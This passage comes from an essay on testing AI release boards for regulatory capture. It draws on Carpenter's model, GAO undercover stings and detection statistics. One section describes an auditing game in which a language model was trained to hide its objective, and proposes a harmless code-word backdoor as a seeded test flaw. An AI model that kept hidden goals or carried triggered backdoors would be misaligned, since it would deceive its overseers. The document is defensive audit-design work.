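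A drug's danger depends partly on its maker, which the regulator learns about over time. In the model's units, the regulator's uncertainty about a new company starts at 1 and falls to 1/(1 + *M*) after *M* approved drugs, ignoring any still under review, so nine approvals reduce it to a tenth. If a familiar company and a newcomer with equally good safety reputations submit drugs with identical trial results, the regulator will approve the familiar company's drug sooner. Large companies become familiar faster because they submit more drugs.

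Carpenter shows that a familiar company with a worse than average safety reputation may still get faster approval than an unknown one, if its reputation is not too bad and the approval comes fairly early in the review.

Companies that reach a market first gain a separate advantage. In the model, patients who have an effective treatment stop pressing for another. Suppose a disease affects 1,000 people and each new drug cures 40 per cent of those who take it. The first drug cures 400 people, but the second cures only 240 of the remaining 600, so the regulator has less reason to approve it quickly. Large companies can often afford to enter new markets earlier, and they can survive a delay that would bankrupt a start-up.

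Carpenter concludes that "Stigler was wrong" to treat an advantage for large companies as sufficient evidence of capture. He proposes a test to distinguish capture from familiarity. If the regulator favors large companies only because it knows them better, the effect of company size should shrink, perhaps to nothing, once researchers account for how many products each company has submitted before. If large companies still do better than small ones with as many past submissions, capture becomes more plausible.

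The test has a weakness, because the number of past submissions measures contact as well as knowledge. Each application also gives a company a chance to befriend the reviewers, so controlling for familiarity could hide cultural capture. Carpenter himself warns that political influence can add to the advantages of familiarity and early entry, so finding those advantages does not rule out capture.

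The test would be hard to run in frontier AI because the few largest developers are also the most familiar. A release board could still reduce the advantage of familiarity by recording when it relied on a company's past conduct and explaining why that conduct was relevant to the new model. A developer's record with earlier models may reveal little about a much more capable one.

### Signs that deserve a closer look

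Some patterns are more informative than a raw approval rate, though each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all reversals favour developers | Only developers can appeal, or the first-stage body is too strict | Whether objectors could appeal, and how often they won |
| The reasons change but the evidence doesn't | The original reasons were poorly written, or new members read the evidence differently | Whether the new reasons first appeared in the company's submissions |
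| Leaders overrule technical staff, always in favour of release | The staff are too cautious, or the leaders give more weight to the benefits | The leaders' written reasons, and what happened after release |
| The company has far more meetings than its critics | It holds most of the information and has to answer questions | Who requested the meetings, and whether the board's position changed after them |
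| Members later work for developers | Few other employers need their skills | How they voted compared with colleagues on the same cases |

Several signs of capture in one case are stronger evidence than one, unless they share a cause other than capture. For example, a difficult application will produce more meetings, more disagreement among staff and more redrafting of the reasons for the decision, even at an honest board.

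People also disagree about what an honest board would have decided. Coglianese observes in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that what people see as capture depends on their definitions, values and assumptions about what would otherwise have happened. A *seeded case*, a test submission with a known flaw, avoids much of this disagreement because its designers know the right answer in advance.

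### Two tests with fake applications

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, has tested medical review boards with a fake proposal. In the United States, such boards must approve many experiments on people before they begin, and some are private businesses. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO invented a company, a researcher and a device to help women heal after surgery, then sent the plan for a human trial to three private boards. The investigators based the device on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn from the market, according to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*.

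One board voted 7 to 0 to approve the trial and called the device "probably very safe". It had asked only for minor edits, including simpler language in the consent form. The application said the FDA had already cleared the device, a claim the board could have disproved by searching a public database. The board also never asked to see the animal studies mentioned in the application.

The other two boards found the plan unacceptable. One asked for the results of the animal studies, and the other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions. A member of one of them called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". But even these boards did not question the researcher's forged medical licence.

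GAO also tested the government's oversight of the boards. It registered a fake review board with the health department, then got the department's approval for its fake company to seek federal research money under that board's supervision. Three employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month, and the department said it did not check whether the information was true. A public authority that licenses AI assessors could also fail to check what applicants submit, so it needs to be tested too.

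GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes a similar investigation of the government's label for energy-efficient products, using four fake companies and 20 fake products. GAO obtained certification for 15 of the products, had two rejected and received no reply about the other three. One certified product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, and GAO reports that nobody questioned its claimed efficiency.

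These results show carelessness rather than capture. Energy Star relied mainly on manufacturers to police themselves, so a fake company with no influence could get a label. Testing one case at each of three medical boards is also too little to establish how common the problem was, especially because GAO had picked boards that required relatively little paperwork.

### How many seeded cases a board needs

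Suppose that a sound release board passes 10 per cent of flawed seeded cases and a captured one passes 30 per cent. An auditor sends 25 such cases, unrelated to one another, and raises an alarm if the board passes six or more. The chance of exactly *k* passes is

C(25, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(25 − *k*),

where *p* is the board's pass rate and C(25, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases from 25. Adding up the chances for six or more gives about 3 per cent for the sound board and 81 per cent for the captured one. The auditor would therefore rarely accuse a sound board, but would miss a captured one about a fifth of the time.

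The more common capture is, the more an alarm can be trusted. If one board in five is captured, 86 per cent of alarms will be correct, but if only one in 20 is, the figure falls to 56 per cent. An alarm is therefore enough to justify investigating a board, but not to conclude that it has been captured.

Real decisions provide much weaker evidence. Suppose that both boards approve 90 per cent of good applications and that 30 per cent of all applications are bad. The sound board will then approve 66 per cent of applications and the captured board 72 per cent. It would take about 440 decisions to tell the boards apart by these rates as reliably as with the 25 seeded cases, or 55 years for a board that hears eight a year. Even then, a change in the share of bad applications could reverse the result. If it fell to 20 per cent, the sound board's approval rate would rise to 74 per cent, which is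 higher than the captured board's rate under the original mix.

Adding 25 full seeded cases to the board's eight real ones would roughly quadruple its work for a year. If the auditor used only five seeded cases and raised an alarm when the board passed two or more, it would wrongly accuse a sound board 8 per cent of the time and catch a captured one only 47 per cent of the time. Spreading 25 cases over five years would keep the work manageable, but many members would change before the test ended.

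An easier method is to alter parts of a file. The auditor could remove a failed test run from a log, or put an error in a risk calculation, and see whether the reviewers notice. The board could handle 25 of these tests in a year. However, they would measure the staff's attention more than the members' willingness to refuse a powerful company.

### Building a realistic AI case

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an "auditing game" in which Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective without revealing it. Other teams then tried to find the objective. According to *AuditBench* (2026), three of the four teams succeeded, and they relied heavily on the training data. The team that failed had no access to that data.

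A release board that misses a hidden flaw may therefore lack access rather than independence. Before using a case, the auditor should give it to several competent outside teams with the same access and time as the board. Their results would show how often a sound board misses the flaw, a rate the calculation assumed to be 10 per cent. *AuditBench* points out that an auditing game can't be repeated with the same people once they know the answer, so each case would work only once with a given panel. *AuditBench* uses a varied set of models with implanted behaviours, and the board's auditor would need a similar set.

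The auditor could start with the real file on a model that a developer had decided not to release, if the developer agreed to share it. The seeded flaw should be serious enough to justify refusal if it were real, but harmless in the test. For instance, a code word might secretly make the model write a fixed, meaningless sentence. The auditor would also need engineers who could answer the board's questions. GAO's investigators withdrew their plan from the two stricter boards because they lacked the expertise to reply. Someone outside the board must hold a sealed list of the seeded cases, so that approving one never leads to a release.

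Keeping the test secret is the hardest part. GAO could invent a small device company, but a board would recognize a fake frontier developer because people in the field know which companies can afford to train such a model. A real developer would therefore have to submit the test case under its own name. Board members might still notice that no executive was calling about it, that the press had heard nothing of the launch, or that the model was weaker than the developer's last one. The developer might also warn the board, and would be most likely to do so if the board was captured.

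The test is much weaker if board members can recognise even some of the seeded cases. If a captured board spots 40 per cent of them and rejects all of those, the share of seeded cases it passes falls from 30 to 18 per cent, and the chance of detecting the capture falls from 81 to 29 per cent. After each round, the auditor should ask members which cases they thought were fake, and discard the round if they guessed much better than chance.

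A board might also judge a seeded case honestly because nobody is lobbying for it, then yield to pressure when billions of dollars are at stake. The auditor could test for favouritism by sending the same partial file to two separate groups of reviewers under different company names. If one name repeatedly got better results, the reason could still be familiarity rather than favouritism, as in Carpenter's model, so the auditor should compare companies with similar histories.

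Seeded cases should also include sound models, because a board can be too strict. Mehta warns that a regulator might punish AI companies that fall out of political favour. If a board refused a sound model under one company's name and passed the same model under another's, it would need to explain why, whichever company it favoured.

### Second panels and later incidents

In a blind re-review, a second panel decides old cases again without seeing the original decisions, much as technicians repeated pollution readings in Gujarat. The cases are real and include some that companies lobbied for. Honest panels will sometimes disagree, so the auditor should look at the direction of the disagreements. Suppose the panels disagree on eight files, and the original board was more lenient in seven of them. If both panels applied the same standard, the original board would be more lenient in seven or more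 of the eight only about 3.5 per cent of the time.

Blinding will be imperfect, since a specialist may recognise a famous model from its test results and remember what happened after launch. The method also misses any bias that both panels share. If the company left a failed test out of the file, or if everyone in the field has adopted the developers' view of risk, the panels will agree and both will be wrong. Including some reviewers from other safety professions or other countries would help with shared views, but reviewers can get a missing test only through better access.

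Counting incidents after release is a way to check a board without relying on anyone's opinion, but it is slow. Suppose a board hears three flawed applications a year, and half of the flawed models it releases cause a visible incident. An auditor who raised an alarm after two incidents in five years would catch a captured board 68 per cent of the time and wrongly accuse a sound one 17 per cent of the time. By then, several dangerous models might have been on sale for years. Counting incidents also misses wrongful holds, so a board that refused every application would have a perfect record on this measure.

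### Who should test the board, and what happens next

The board should not run these tests itself, and neither should a developer or the official who appoints the board's members. ProMarket describes Carpenter's doubts about the alternatives: courts are poorly suited to deciding whether influence amounts to capture, inspectors general have the powers to trace influence but may be too busy, and universities increasingly depend on money from companies and governments.

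An audit office that reports to the legislature seems the best tester for a public board. GAO has run undercover tests, but it would have to hire specialists to build the models. Those specialists would be under the same conflict-of-interest rules as the board's reviewers. A company's own board is harder to test because the company could cancel the tester's contract, so the board's charter should guarantee the tester's funding and access for several years.

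The auditor should fix the number of cases and the alarm level before starting, and deposit a record of both with someone independent. The auditor should publish the pass rates each year but keep unused cases secret.

The consequences for GAO's targets varied. Coast IRB, the medical board that approved the fake trial, announced the next month that it would close once other boards had taken over its work, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* reports that Energy Star tightened its certification and enforcement. A country with a single release board can't send its cases elsewhere, so Energy Star's reform is the more useful precedent.

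After an alarm, the auditor should first find out at what stage the review failed to stop each flaw. If nobody had the records needed to spot it, the board needs better access. If the reviewers had the records but no time to read them, the board needs more staff or longer deadlines. If the reviewers reported the flaw and the board members approved the model anyway, the auditor should examine the members' contacts, finances and later jobs. Only this last pattern suggests capture, and even then the members may have had a defensible reason.

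While the investigation continues, a temporary outside panel should check new approvals before they take effect, starting with any plan to publish a model's weights. It should also re-examine recent approvals of hosted models, because the developer can still withdraw those models. The charter's limits on removing members should still apply, because a bad test score would give a minister or chief executive a better excuse for dismissing the whole board than Kennedy had with the vaccine committee.
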